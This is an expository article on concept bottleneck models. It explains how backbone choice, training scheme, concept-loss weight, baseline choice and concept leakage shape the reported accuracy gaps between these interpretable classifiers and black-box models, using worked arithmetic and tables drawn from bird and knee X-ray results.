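# How baseline, backbone and reporting choices shape concept bottleneck accuracy comparisons

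## What an accuracy gap compares

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first estimates a list of properties people have named in advance, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. The design appeals to people who need to check predictions. For example, a radiologist can see which findings led to an arthritis grade, correct a wrong one, and see whether the grade changes. The constraint may reduce accuracy, because information the named properties leave out should no longer reach the answer. Researchers measure any loss by training an ordinary network without the constraint and comparing the two models' accuracy.

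*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these models their name and the form that most later work follows. Earlier versions existed for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks overtook them, which led to a belief that interpretable concepts reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept, and f turns those numbers into a label. The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives only g(x), never x itself.

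In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, g is a large image network whose last layer has 112 outputs, one for each bird attribute. A sigmoid function converts each output into a probability between 0 and 1. For a photograph of a crow, g might output 0.97 for black wings, 0.90 for a plain back, 0.04 for a striped back, and a score for each of the other 109 attributes. The label predictor f is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies every concept score by a weight and adds up the results, and the species with the highest total is the prediction. If g scores the wings as brown, the total for "crow" falls, and f can't correct the mistake because it doesn't receive the pixels. A birdwatcher can correct it by overwriting the wing score.

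Task accuracy is how often the final label is right. Concept accuracy is how often the predicted concepts match the concept labels, averaged over concepts. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues reached about 97% concept accuracy on birds, which means three or four wrong attributes out of 112 in a typical photograph. This figure somewhat overstates how well the model recognizes concepts, because most attributes are absent from most birds, and a predictor that always answered "absent" would be right more than half the time.

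### The black box and its backbone

The concept bottleneck model is compared with a black-box baseline, a model without a concept constraint. Some researchers train a whole network on the labels as the baseline, as Koh and colleagues did, and others fit only a small classifier on top of an existing network.

Both models almost always start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large, general collection of images (pretraining). The backbone turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features. The CBM puts a concept layer and a label layer on top of the features, while the black box predicts the label directly from them. The researcher can either freeze the backbone's weights or continue training them on the new task, which is called fine-tuning. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned an Inception-v3 for birds and a ResNet-18 for X-rays, both pretrained on ImageNet. When the backbone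 is frozen, the black box is usually a linear probe, a single linear classifier trained on the features.

Nothing in these definitions forces the two models to share a backbone. They share one only if the authors arrange it.

### Where the concepts come from

The CBMs of Koh and colleagues need a person to label which concepts are present in every training image, and few datasets have such labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) therefore built post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to an already trained and usually frozen backbone. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and fitted a linear classifier to the backbone's features. The concept's vector is the direction that best separates the two groups, and a new image's score is the extent of its features along that vector. The paired images can come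 from a different dataset than the one the model has to classify.

Their second route needs no labelled images. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI whose image encoder and text encoder place a picture and a fitting description close together in a shared space. The text encoder's vector for the word "stripes" can therefore serve as the concept. The concepts still have to be chosen, and later authors used a language model for this. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, filtered the answers, and trained a layer on the backbone so that each of its outputs follows CLIP's score for one concept. Their method works with any backbone. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, also took their concepts from GPT-3, as short descriptive phrases,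 but used CLIP itself as the backbone. Their method, LaBo, scores each concept by the dot product of the image vector and the text vector.

The source of the concepts affects what a comparison holds constant. A CBM with human labels learns from information that a black box trained on species names doesn't have. A post-hoc CBM may get no human concept labels, but it uses what CLIP learned from captioned images. A black-box probe on CLIP's image features also uses much of that learning, while an ordinary ResNet does not.

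### The datasets

Most CBM papers report results on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the photographs from Flickr and had crowdworkers record 312 yes-or-no attributes for each, including fifteen for belly colour (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). The records are noisy, since one worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", for example, every crow gets it. They then kept the attributes that held for at least 10 species, which left 112 concepts.

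As a result, all photographs of a species share one list of concept labels, including those in which the wing isn't visible. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the shared labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that recognises the species could score 100% on concepts by outputting that species' list. Caltech, which hosts CUB, also warns that the dataset's images overlap with those in ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have trained on some of the test photographs.

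Koh and colleagues' other dataset, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), has 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The model first predicts 10 concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to predict a four-level severity grade. Radiologists graded the concepts for each knee, so two knees with the same severity grade can have different concept labels, unlike two birds of the same species in CUB. Koh and colleagues treat the severity grade as a number and report the root mean square error, where lower is better.

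Post-hoc CBMs extended evaluation to general image datasets that have no human concept labels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 everyday classes respectively. Places365 contains scenes and ImageNet mostly objects, each with between one and two million training images. Some authors use ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

### Splitting the gap

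The accuracy gap is black-box task accuracy minus CBM task accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive gap means the CBM is less accurate. On CUB, the standard network of Koh and colleagues classified 82.5% of the birds correctly and their most accurate CBM 80.1%, a gap of 2.4 points. On the X-rays, the CBM had a lower error than the standard network, 0.418 compared with 0.441.

Now let the two models stand on different backbones. Write BB(A) for the accuracy of a black box on backbone A, and CBM(B) for the accuracy of a CBM on backbone B. Adding and subtracting BB(B) changes nothing, so

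BB(A) − CBM(B) = (BB(A) − BB(B)) + (BB(B) − CBM(B)).

The left side is the gap a paper reports. The first term on the right compares two black-box models, neither of which uses concepts. Only the second term measures how much accuracy is lost by adding the bottleneck.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes and CBMs to the same frozen backbones on ImageNet100. The probe reached 91.30% accuracy on a ResNet and 96.56% on the newer Perception Encoder. CBMs with concept scores from SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, reached 90.12% and 96.14%, respectively.

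| Black box on | CBM on | Reported gap | Backbone term | Bottleneck term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ResNet | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Perception Encoder | Perception Encoder | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Perception Encoder | ResNet | 6.44 | 5.26 | 1.18 |
| ResNet | Perception Encoder | −4.84 | −5.26 | 0.42 |

An author with these four models could report that concepts lower accuracy by more than six points, or that they raise it by almost five. In every row, the bottleneck itself lowers accuracy by about a point or less. Tapli and colleagues compare like with like in this experiment; the mixed rows show the gaps that unmatched comparisons would produce.

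The bottleneck term also differs between the two backbones, so the accuracy lost to a bottleneck depends on the backbone. The difference between 1.18 and 0.42 doesn't support a strong conclusion, though, because the figures come without any spread over repeated runs and the relative increases in error are close. The CBM makes about 14% more mistakes than the probe on the ResNet and about 12% more on the Perception Encoder.

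This arithmetic requires BB(B), the accuracy of a black-box model with the same backbone as the CBM. If a paper does not report it, readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the gap the concepts caused.

The identity still holds if A and B stand for whole recipes, including the backbone, training images, preprocessing, search over settings, and labels. Each difference between the recipes adds a term of the first kind, a difference between two black boxes. Such terms can be large even when the backbones have the same name. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on CUB from a public repository and reported 61.2% accuracy for it and 58.8% for their post-hoc CBM, a gap of 2.4 points. Oikarinen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CUB from the same repository and reported 76.70%. Measured against that figure, the gap for the same post-hoc CBM would be 17.9 points, of which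 15.5 are the difference between the two black boxes. A different checkpoint or different preprocessing might explain that difference, which can't come from the concepts because neither black box uses them.

Unequal supervision can have the opposite effect and hide some of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues also trained an unconstrained network with the concept labels as an additional training target, and its error on CUB was 16.2%, against 17.5% for the standard network. Their best CBM trails this network by 3.7 points and the standard network by 2.4. The 2.4-point gap therefore combines a 3.7-point loss from the bottleneck with a 1.3-point gain from the extra supervision.

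Training the two models on different amounts of data would also affect the accuracy gap. After choosing the settings for each bird model, Koh and colleagues retrained it on the training and validation images together. Anyone who trained a new CBM on the training images alone and compared it with their black-box accuracy would attribute the effect of the missing images to concepts. When several such differences occur at once, the terms still add up to the reported gap, but the size of each term can depend on the order in which one removes the differences.

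### What people conclude from the number

The accuracy gap matters a good deal in arguments over whether to use concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Oikarinen and colleagues begin by stating that a CBM's accuracy is "often significantly lower" than a standard network's, and they call this a barrier to practical use. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the same reason for their work, as do Tapli and colleagues, who write that the loss discourages practitioners wherever accuracy is critical. On this view, interpretability reduces accuracy, so a hospital that wants the most accurate reading of an X-ray has a reason to do without it.

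Other researchers read gaps as evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy little or not at all. Koh and colleagues called their models competitive with standard ones. Yang and colleagues went further and offered LaBo as evidence against the belief that interpretable models perform worse. They compared it with linear probes on 11 datasets, at six training-set sizes. With all the training data, the probes averaged 87.38% and LaBo 85.72%, a gap of 1.66 points. With one image per class, the probes averaged 51.69% and LaBo 63.35%, a gap of −11.66 points. Averaged over all six sizes, LaBo was 1.5 points more accurate.

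LaBo and the probe both use CLIP as their backbone, so the backbone term is zero, but the supervision term probably isn't. LaBo initializes its label predictor with GPT-3's pairing of concepts with classes, which the probe lacks, and this information should help most when there is only one training image per class. LaBo's lead at one image per class is therefore good evidence that language-model knowledge helps a classifier with very little data, but weaker evidence that a bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy. The full-data result suggests that it does, by a small amount.

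Recent work still claims parity. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains a black-box teacher on the same frozen backbone as its CBM and uses the teacher's outputs to decide which concepts to keep. The introduction states that the CBM matches or exceeds the teacher's accuracy across six vision and two text datasets. The abstract claims only that the CBM stays close to the black-box reference, so the CBM could be slightly less accurate than the teacher.

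## Training scheme and concept-loss weight of the reported model

Authors calculate an accuracy gap using one bottleneck model, usually chosen from several. Koh and colleagues trained four versions on the same bird photographs, with the same backbone and 112 concepts, and got error rates from 19.9% to 24.3%. In all four, g predicts the concepts and f predicts the label. The versions differ in their training objective and in whether f receives the concept scores before or after a sigmoid. On birds, the choice among these four changes the gap more than the choice among the paper's three black-box models.

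### The three objectives

Let c be the true concept labels of a training image and y its true class. The concept loss L_C grows as the predicted concepts move away from the true ones, and it adds up over all k concepts. L_Y is the corresponding loss for the label. With each Σ running over the training images, the objectives are:

- Independent training: choose g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
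- Sequential training: choose g in the same way, then hold it fixed and choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training: choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)], with λ > 0.

Under independent training, f learns from the true concept values and is exposed to g's mistakes only at test time. Sequential training lets f adapt to those mistakes, for instance by giving less weight to an attribute that g often gets wrong. In both schemes, g learns from the concept labels alone.

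Joint training lets the label loss change g as well. Suppose two species of sparrow differ mainly in an eye stripe that g often misses. Training g on the concept loss alone would only push it to predict the stripe as accurately as possible. Under joint training, g can also reduce the label loss by raising an unrelated score, such as the one for leg colour, for one species and lowering it for the other. This change lowers the joint objective whenever it reduces the label loss by more than λ times the increase in concept loss.

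If λ is 0, the joint objective does not use the concept labels. The middle layer still has one unit per concept, but no unit is trained to predict its concept, so f(g(x)) is an ordinary network with a narrow layer, which is the standard model of Koh and colleagues.

Dividing the objective by λ gives L_C(g(x), c) + (1/λ) L_Y(f(g(x)), y), which has the same minimizers. As λ grows, the label term affects g less, and g approaches the one that concept training alone would find. But f appears only in the label term, so however small that term's weight, the best f is still the one that best predicts labels from g's outputs. The limit is therefore the sequential model, which trains g on concepts alone and fits f to its outputs. No value of λ, however large, gives the independent model, because that model's f never trains on g's outputs.

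These limits describe the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that with λ above about 10, training could favor the concepts and leave their models poor at the task.

The accuracy gap between a joint model and the standard model therefore depends on λ. The gap goes to zero as λ does, because the two models become the same. On birds, it should approach the sequential model's gap of 6.8 points as λ grows. An author who reports one joint model reports the gap only for the λ they chose.

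### The gaps on birds

In the sequential and joint models for birds, the label predictor takes logits, the raw concept scores before the sigmoid, as input. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model with the same λ whose label predictor takes the probabilities instead. They compared their CBMs with three networks without a concept constraint: a standard model that keeps the 112-unit layer, a "no bottleneck" network that removes it, and a multitask network that is also trained on the concept labels.

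The table gives the gap in percentage points for each pairing, with the error rates in the headings.

| CBM | Standard (17.5%) | No bottleneck (17.3%) | Multitask (16.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (19.9%) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Joint through a sigmoid (22.4%) | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Independent (24.0%) | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Sequential (24.3%) | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |

The largest of the twelve gaps is more than three times the smallest, even though all twelve come from one paper, one dataset and one backbone. Changing how the CBM is trained (down a column) changes the gap by 4.4 points, while changing the black box (along a row) changes it by 1.3. So a reader who knows which black box a paper used, but not how the CBM was trained, is missing the choice that affects the gap more.

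Most of these differences are larger than the variation across random seeds. Two standard deviations are 0.6 points for the joint and sequential models, 1.2 for the independent model and 0.8 for the standard model. Other seeds could easily change the order of the independent and sequential models, but not the joint model's lead over both. The paper gives no spread for the sigmoid version.

Removing the 112-unit layer changed the error by 0.2 points (the "no bottleneck" column), which is within the noise. The gap therefore comes from tying the units to bird attributes, not from the layer being narrow.

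### The gaps on X-rays

The CBMs are more accurate than the black boxes on the knee X-rays, by a margin that depends on which black box is used. The severity grade runs from 0 to 3. The table subtracts each black box's root mean square error, as reported by Koh and colleagues, from the CBM's, so a positive number again means the CBM is less accurate.

| CBM | Standard (0.441) | No bottleneck (0.443) | Multitask (0.425) |
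|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (0.435) | −0.006 | −0.008 | +0.010 |
| Sequential (0.418) | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.007 |
| Joint (0.418) | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.007 |

The sequential and joint CBMs have an error 0.023 lower than the standard model's. About 70% of this advantage disappears when the black box is also trained on the radiologists' concept grades. The CBMs' error is only 0.007 lower than that of the resulting multitask network, and two standard deviations of the multitask error are 0.010. This difference is too small to show that a bottleneck improves accuracy, though the figures suggest that it reduces accuracy little, if at all, on this task.

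A calculation in the same paper points to the same source for the advantage. Koh and colleagues consider a linear world in which the input has d dimensions, k concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. They compare an independent CBM with a direct regression from input to label. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With many training examples, the CBM's excess error divided by the direct regression's is at most

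((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise variances of the concepts and the label. If there are a hundred input dimensions for every concept, and the concepts have a tenth of the label's noise, the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1, or 0.1. The CBM then has a tenth of the excess error. If concepts and label are equally noisy, the bound rises to about one half. The direct regression gets no concept labels in this calculation, so the result concerns the value of cleaner supervision as much as the value of a bottleneck. It also assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, which favours the CBM.

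The same caution applies to data efficiency. On X-rays, the sequential CBM matched the standard model with about a quarter of the data, but it also trained on ten concept grades per X-ray that the standard model didn't use.

### How Koh and colleagues chose λ

Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the joint model with the highest task accuracy "while maintaining high concept accuracy" on the validation images. They chose λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for X-rays.

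The rule is sensible, but two people could apply it and report different gaps because it doesn't define "high" numerically. Someone who interprets the word more strictly would choose a larger λ and tend to report a larger gap. In the paper's plot for birds, joint models with lower λ have smaller task errors. Since the search maximises task accuracy and only requires concept accuracy to stay high, it tends towards the smallest λ that still looks acceptable.

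Average concept accuracy is also a lenient measure on birds. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes for the 112 attributes to the standard network, which had no concept training, and the probes were 90.7% accurate, compared with about 97% for the CBMs. An accuracy in the low nineties is therefore about what one can recover from a network that was never trained on concepts. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly calling an attribute absent, separates the two more clearly, at 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the CBMs.

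The side condition may have made little difference for the bird model anyway. The reported joint model has a concept error of 3.1%, slightly lower than the 3.4% of the sequential and independent models, so by this measure training g on the label loss as well did not harm the concepts. One likely reason is that birds of the same species share concept labels, which a network can reproduce by recognising the species. g could then begin to encode the species without lowering concept accuracy. On X-rays, which have no such shared labels, the joint model's concept error is slightly higher than the sequential model's, 0.543 against 0.527.

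The values of λ are hard to compare, even within one paper. In the joint objective, λ multiplies the sum of the concept losses, so λ = 0.01 with 112 concepts puts a weight of 1.12 on the average concept loss, while λ = 1 with ten concepts puts a weight of 10 on it. Someone who averages the concept loss instead of summing it needs a λ of 1.12 to reproduce the bird setting. The bird model also uses cross-entropy while the X-ray model uses squared error, and the sizes of these losses are not comparable. Without the exact form of the loss, readers cannot tell from λ how strongly the concepts were trained.

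If λ is too small, correcting a joint model's concepts can increase its error. Koh and colleagues trained a further joint model on the X-rays with λ = 0.01, then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. For the models they reported, correcting just two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the λ = 0.01 model, inserting the true concepts slightly raised the error. Evidently, f did not use this model's concept scores as measures of the concepts they were named after.

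### How a concept score carries label information

This mismatch is a symptom of leakage, which occurs when concept scores contain label information beyond what the named concepts express. Joint training encourages leakage, but it can also occur without it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, removed every four and five, and trained a sequential CBM to tell odd from even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five".

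The true value of both concepts is "no" for every image, so a predictor that used only these values could only guess, but the CBM was right 69% of the time.

This happens because the scores are continuous, or "soft". A classifier's probability for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so it should get a slightly higher score, even if both scores are far below one half. The exact score therefore depends on where the image lies relative to the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction along which the digit images vary. That direction alone can predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The label predictor f, trained on the scores, learns what it can from this information.

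Soft concept scores also leak information when the concepts have no meaning. When Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the digits with random concepts, defined by arbitrary cuts through the space of images, the scores again contained much of the data's structure, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts. This matters for the comparisons with post-hoc CBMs, which often have hundreds of concepts and continuous scores.

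Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers, each positive half the time, and set the label to 1 if at least two were positive. They gave the CBM concept labels for the signs of only two of the numbers. Those two signs determine the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the third number. A rule that uses only the two true concepts can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, can be at most 0.875, and a network given the true concepts reached that limit. The joint CBM reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent.

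That CBM would have almost no accuracy gap against any black box, so a reader would wrongly conclude that two concepts are enough for the task. Predictions from those two concepts alone are no better than chance in half of the cases.

The obvious remedy for leakage is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, making the concepts "hard". Researchers disagree about how well this works. Parisini and colleagues treat an independent CBM with hard concepts as free of leakage by definition, and on their datasets they measure leakage scores close to zero for such models. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts can capture more about the data than one would expect. Both findings can hold because Parisini and colleagues measure what single concepts or pairs reveal. Many rounded scores together can identify an image even if each one reveals little.

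### Measuring the leak

Leakage lowers the reported gap without reducing the accuracy lost by relying on the named concepts, so it would be useful to know how much leakage a given CBM has. Several groups have proposed measures since 2025, but not all of them work on the bird data.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the simplest definition of leakage, as the amount by which a CBM's task accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. In the example with three numbers, this would be close to 25 points. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead use information theory to measure how much the predicted scores ĉ reduce uncertainty about the label y when the true concepts c are already known: H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c). They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true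 concepts and another on the true concepts and scores. In a preliminary test on synthetic data, the measure fell as λ rose, as it should.

Both measures would return zero for any CBM on CUB with its 112 shared concepts, however much the CBM's scores depend on the species. Parisini and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true CUB concepts, and it reached an accuracy of 1.000 because the lists of attributes identify the species. No CBM can exceed that accuracy, and the true concepts leave no uncertainty about the label for the scores to reduce.

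One way to avoid this is to look at fewer concepts at a time. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts by their correlation with the label, weakest first. It then trains two linear classifiers on the first few concepts, one using their true values and one using their predicted scores, and repeats this as it adds more concepts. If the predicted scores of weakly correlated concepts predict the label better than their true values do, those concepts leak.

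Parisini and colleagues go down to single concepts. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. The score asks how much more the predicted "black wings" reveals about the species than the true "black wings" does. A companion score does the same for what one concept reveals about another.

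To validate the scores, they compared them with the drop in accuracy caused by inserting true concepts. They measured this drop as the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the CBM's own label predictor when all its concepts were replaced with true values. On CUB, the concepts-task score had a correlation of 0.72 with this drop across models. On a set of skin-lesion images, the correlation was 0.49.

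They also trained joint CBMs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. Both models had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. When the true concepts were inserted, task accuracy stayed the same for the λ = 0.1 model but fell by 67.4 points for the λ = 0.01 model. Concept and task accuracy can therefore both look perfect even when f relies on small variations in the concept scores, which disappear when someone sets the scores to exactly 0 or 1.

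Parisini and colleagues also found that raising λ reduces leakage only down to a floor, which is higher for logits than for probabilities. In the bird results, passing the joint model's scores through a sigmoid raised its error by 2.5 points. Koh and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder. The leakage finding suggests that it may also leave less room for extra information, but Koh and colleagues' figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

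Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test for leakage by training several CBMs from different random starts and connecting the concept predictor of one to the label predictor of another. If a score for "black wings" means black wings in both models, the combination should work about as well as the originals. It should fail if the scores instead carry information that only the label predictor trained with them can use.

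On CUB with λ = 1, exchanging label predictors between joint CBMs made almost no difference to accuracy, which averaged 70.7% with their own predictors and 70.2% with one another's. This is good evidence against a private code in those models, but two things limit what can be inferred about other joint CBMs on birds. First, the printed objective does not specify whether the concept loss is a sum or an average over the 112 concepts. If it is an average, λ = 1 gives each concept nearly the same weight as Koh and colleagues' λ = 0.01. If it is a sum, the concept training is a hundred times stronger than theirs, and the result is little evidence about their model. Second, the exchange would also succeed if every concept predictor recognised the species and returned its list of attributes, since they would all return the same list.

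### The case for each kind of model

Even if the full set of CUB concepts identifies every species, most real concept sets are incomplete, meaning that the input still adds information about the label once the concepts are known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that complete sets are rare in practice because labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. With an incomplete set, a model without leakage must be inaccurate, and people are reluctant to use an inaccurate model however good its explanations are. On this view, some leakage is desirable, and the aim should be to control it.

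The evidence comes from CUB with only 22 of its concepts. An independent CBM reached 47.61% accuracy. A hybrid model, which gives the label predictor 500 unnamed numbers in addition to the 22 concepts, reached 73.31%. The two predicted the named concepts about equally well. The hybrid's accuracy also rose as a user corrected more concepts with their true values.

This last property required a change in training. Large hybrids and joint models that read logits became almost impossible to correct when Espinosa Zarlenga trained them in the usual way on the reduced concept set. An additional loss fixed this by measuring label errors after true concepts replace the predicted ones, which trains the label predictor to use the true values of the named concepts. As the weight of this loss grows without limit, the procedure approaches independent training. With a moderate weight, the hybrid and the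 independent CBM shared an average of 4.31 of their five most important bottleneck units for a species, nearly the 4.45 shared by two independent CBMs. Without the additional loss, they shared 2.01.

These results are a good reason to use hybrid models, but not to report their accuracy as that of a concept bottleneck. A hybrid computes its label partly from 500 unnamed numbers, so it falls outside the definition of a CBM. The 25.7-point difference between the hybrid and the independent CBM roughly measures how much the 22 concepts leave out, and a gap computed from the hybrid would hide that.

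The main argument for independent training is that the model responds well to corrections. Its label predictor, f, trains on true concept values, so when a radiologist corrects a concept, f receives the kind of input it trained on. On X-rays, Koh and colleagues' independent model had slightly higher error than the other two before any correction, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected. Corrections also helped the independent model most on birds. Part of the advantage on birds may be an artefact, because no logit naturally corresponds to a true concept value. For models that take logits as input, the researchers had to substitute a very high or very low logit from the training data.

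Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of what can go wrong otherwise. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If joint training has stored signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly erases those signs too, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

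Independent training does not train f on g's errors, so the gap includes some loss from this mismatch as well as from the bottleneck. The sequential model avoids the mismatch, so comparing the two models gives a rough idea of its size. On birds, the sequential model was no more accurate than the independent model, so the mismatch probably accounts for little of the 6.5 points. On X-rays, it was 0.017 better, but the independent model's results vary by more than that between seeds.

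On full CUB, the true concepts identify the species, so incomplete concepts can't explain the joint model's 4.1-point lead over the independent one. The lead could come from slightly better concept predictions, though the difference in concept error is only about a third of an attribute per photograph. It could also come from the scores carrying information about the species beyond the attributes.

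In an experiment run for a different purpose, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They matched each species with one type of place in training and shuffled the pairs for the test. The standard model's error rose to 62.7%. The joint and independent CBMs both had an error of 48.2%, and the sequential one 49.6%, so the joint model's lead disappeared. If that lead on ordinary photographs came from predicting the named attributes more accurately, one would expect some of it to survive a change of background. The result fits leakage better, but a single experiment with its own training data isn't conclusive.

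The accuracy losses of the independent and joint models measure different things. The independent model's loss is the better estimate of the accuracy lost by predicting birds from their named attributes alone. It is 6.5 points against the standard network, or 7.8 if the black box also gets the concept labels. The joint model's 2.4 points are the loss from requiring a network to predict attributes as an intermediate step, with some freedom to encode other information in those predictions. That is a legitimate figure for someone who wants an accurate model with readable concepts, provided that correcting the concepts still works.

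### Task accuracy against concept accuracy

Authors can avoid arguing over one λ by training joint models at several values and plotting task error against concept error. The resulting curve runs from the standard model to the sequential model. Koh and colleagues drew such a plot for both datasets. On X-rays they found little trade-off, since some models had low error on both measures. On birds, the standard model and the joint models with low λ had the lowest task errors. They write in the text that they observed no trade-off overall, but acknowledge "some trade-off" on birds in the plot's caption. The λ = 0.01 row in the results table does not show this trade-off on its own.

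A curve shows whether a small change in λ would greatly improve the reported model's task accuracy. It also makes comparisons between methods fairer. If one paper reports a gap of 2 points at 90% concept accuracy and another reports 4 points at 97%, readers can't tell which method is better. With both curves, they could compare the gaps at the same concept accuracy, and might find that the first paper simply chose a smaller λ.

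The two axes still don't measure some of the leakage, but the sweep by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez includes the missing quantities. Their task is to sort pictures of coloured shapes into five classes using ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position. The table gives percentages for joint CBMs, averaged over five runs or over pairs of those runs.

| λ | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy with another model's label predictor | Label predictor's accuracy on true concepts |
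|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 56.6 | 26.1 | 33.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 51.6 | 20.5 | 23.3 |

Task accuracy barely changes, so a search based only on task accuracy would give no reason to prefer λ = 1. All three models would show an accuracy gap of about zero against a perfect black box. But in the lower two rows the concepts have lost their meaning. Every picture has four of the ten attributes, so always predicting "absent" would give 60% concept accuracy, more than either of these models achieves. With another model's label predictor, their task accuracy falls close to the 20% expected from guessing. The results vary widely between pairings. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to each run assigning its own meanings to units, so that a few pairs match by chance.

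Here concept accuracy reveals the problem, and a plot of the two accuracies would be enough to reject the lower rows. Such a plot would not distinguish the two 3dshapes models of Parisini and colleagues, which both score 1.000 on concept and task accuracy, although one loses two thirds of its task accuracy when it receives correct concepts. Telling such models apart requires also reporting, at each λ on the curve, the task accuracy after true concepts replace all the predicted ones. This takes no retraining, only the test images' concept labels and one more pass through f.

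## Which black-box model serves as the baseline

An accuracy gap also depends on which black-box model is the baseline, and authors have at least seven kinds to choose from. Koh and colleagues compared their bird models with three of them, and the gap varied by only 1.3 points. The choice can matter far more when the backbone is frozen. On CIFAR-100, the same CBM is 5 points less accurate than one baseline and almost 7 points more accurate than another.

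### Kinds of baseline

| Baseline | Construction | What the accuracy gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned bottleneck | The CBM's own network, trained on labels only, with the units of the concept layer left free | The loss from tying those units to named concepts |
| No bottleneck | The same network without the concept layer | The same loss, plus any loss from a narrow layer |
| Multitask network | A network that learns labels and concepts side by side | The loss from predicting the label only through the concepts, with equal supervision |
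| Sparse linear probe | One linear layer on frozen features, with only a few non-zero weights per class | The difference between a few named concepts and a few raw features |
| Dense linear probe | The same layer with no limit on its weights | The loss from replacing the features with concept scores |
| Small nonlinear head | A network of two or so layers on frozen features | The loss from the concepts and from a linear label predictor together |
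| Fine-tuned network | Backbone and classifier both trained on the task | The total loss against a model free to use the whole backbone |

The four baselines at the bottom of the table become steadily more flexible. A sparse probe is a dense probe with most weights at zero, a small network can imitate a linear layer, and fine-tuning may leave the backbone as it was. Each should therefore fit the training data at least as well as the one above it. Test accuracy usually follows the same order, although a flexible model can overfit a small dataset. If S, D, N and F are the test accuracies of the sparse probe, the dense probe, the nonlinear head and the fine-tuned network, then

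F − CBM = (F − N) + (N − D) + (D − S) + (S − CBM).

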